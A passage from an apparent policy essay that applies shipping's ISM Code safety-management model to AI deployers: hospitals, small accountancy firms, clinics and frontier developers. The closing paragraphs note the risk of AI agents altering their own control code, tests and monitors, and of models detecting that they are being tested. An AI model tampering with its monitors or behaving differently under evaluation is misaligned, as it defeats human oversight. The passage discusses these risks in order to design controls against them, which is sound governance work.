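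Defenders of process standards can answer that an organisation without a process may have no named person responsible, no incident records and nothing for an outsider to compare with practice. Researchers could expose the false rest records partly because ships had to keep records. This defence holds if somebody makes the comparison. A process standard for AI is worth having if it also requires tests of what happens in use. With documents alone, it would probably reproduce shipping's paperwork problem.

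### Which deployers the model fits

A hospital resembles a shipping company more closely than a small firm or a frontier developer does. Mistakes there can kill, staff work in shifts and managers are often elsewhere. It is also large enough to pay for an oversight lead and audits. Its main additional needs are protection against shared failures and a way to find harm that patients can't recognise.

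A small accountancy firm that uses an AI assistant to draft letters needs much less than a full safety management system, which would probably take more time than it saved. The firm could keep a list of the assistant's mistakes, require a human to check anything that goes to a client, and name one person who can switch the assistant off. But how dangerous the use is matters more than the number of employees. A clinic with six staff that lets an agent adjust medication should follow the hospital's example and share an overseer or auditor with other clinics.

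A frontier developer has the money and staff to do everything the ISM Code requires. Direct access to the board, protection for people who report problems, and outside audits are all suitable for it. But it both builds and uses its models, so the people who decide how to train a model may work closely with those who monitor its use. Its agents may also have access to the code and tests meant to keep them under control.

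Bengio and colleagues note that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, which may make the oversight hard for people to understand and verify. A developer therefore needs technical controls that shipping never needed, such as monitors that its AI agents can't alter and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. An ISM-style system can assign responsibility for these controls and check whether staff use them, but it can't supply them.
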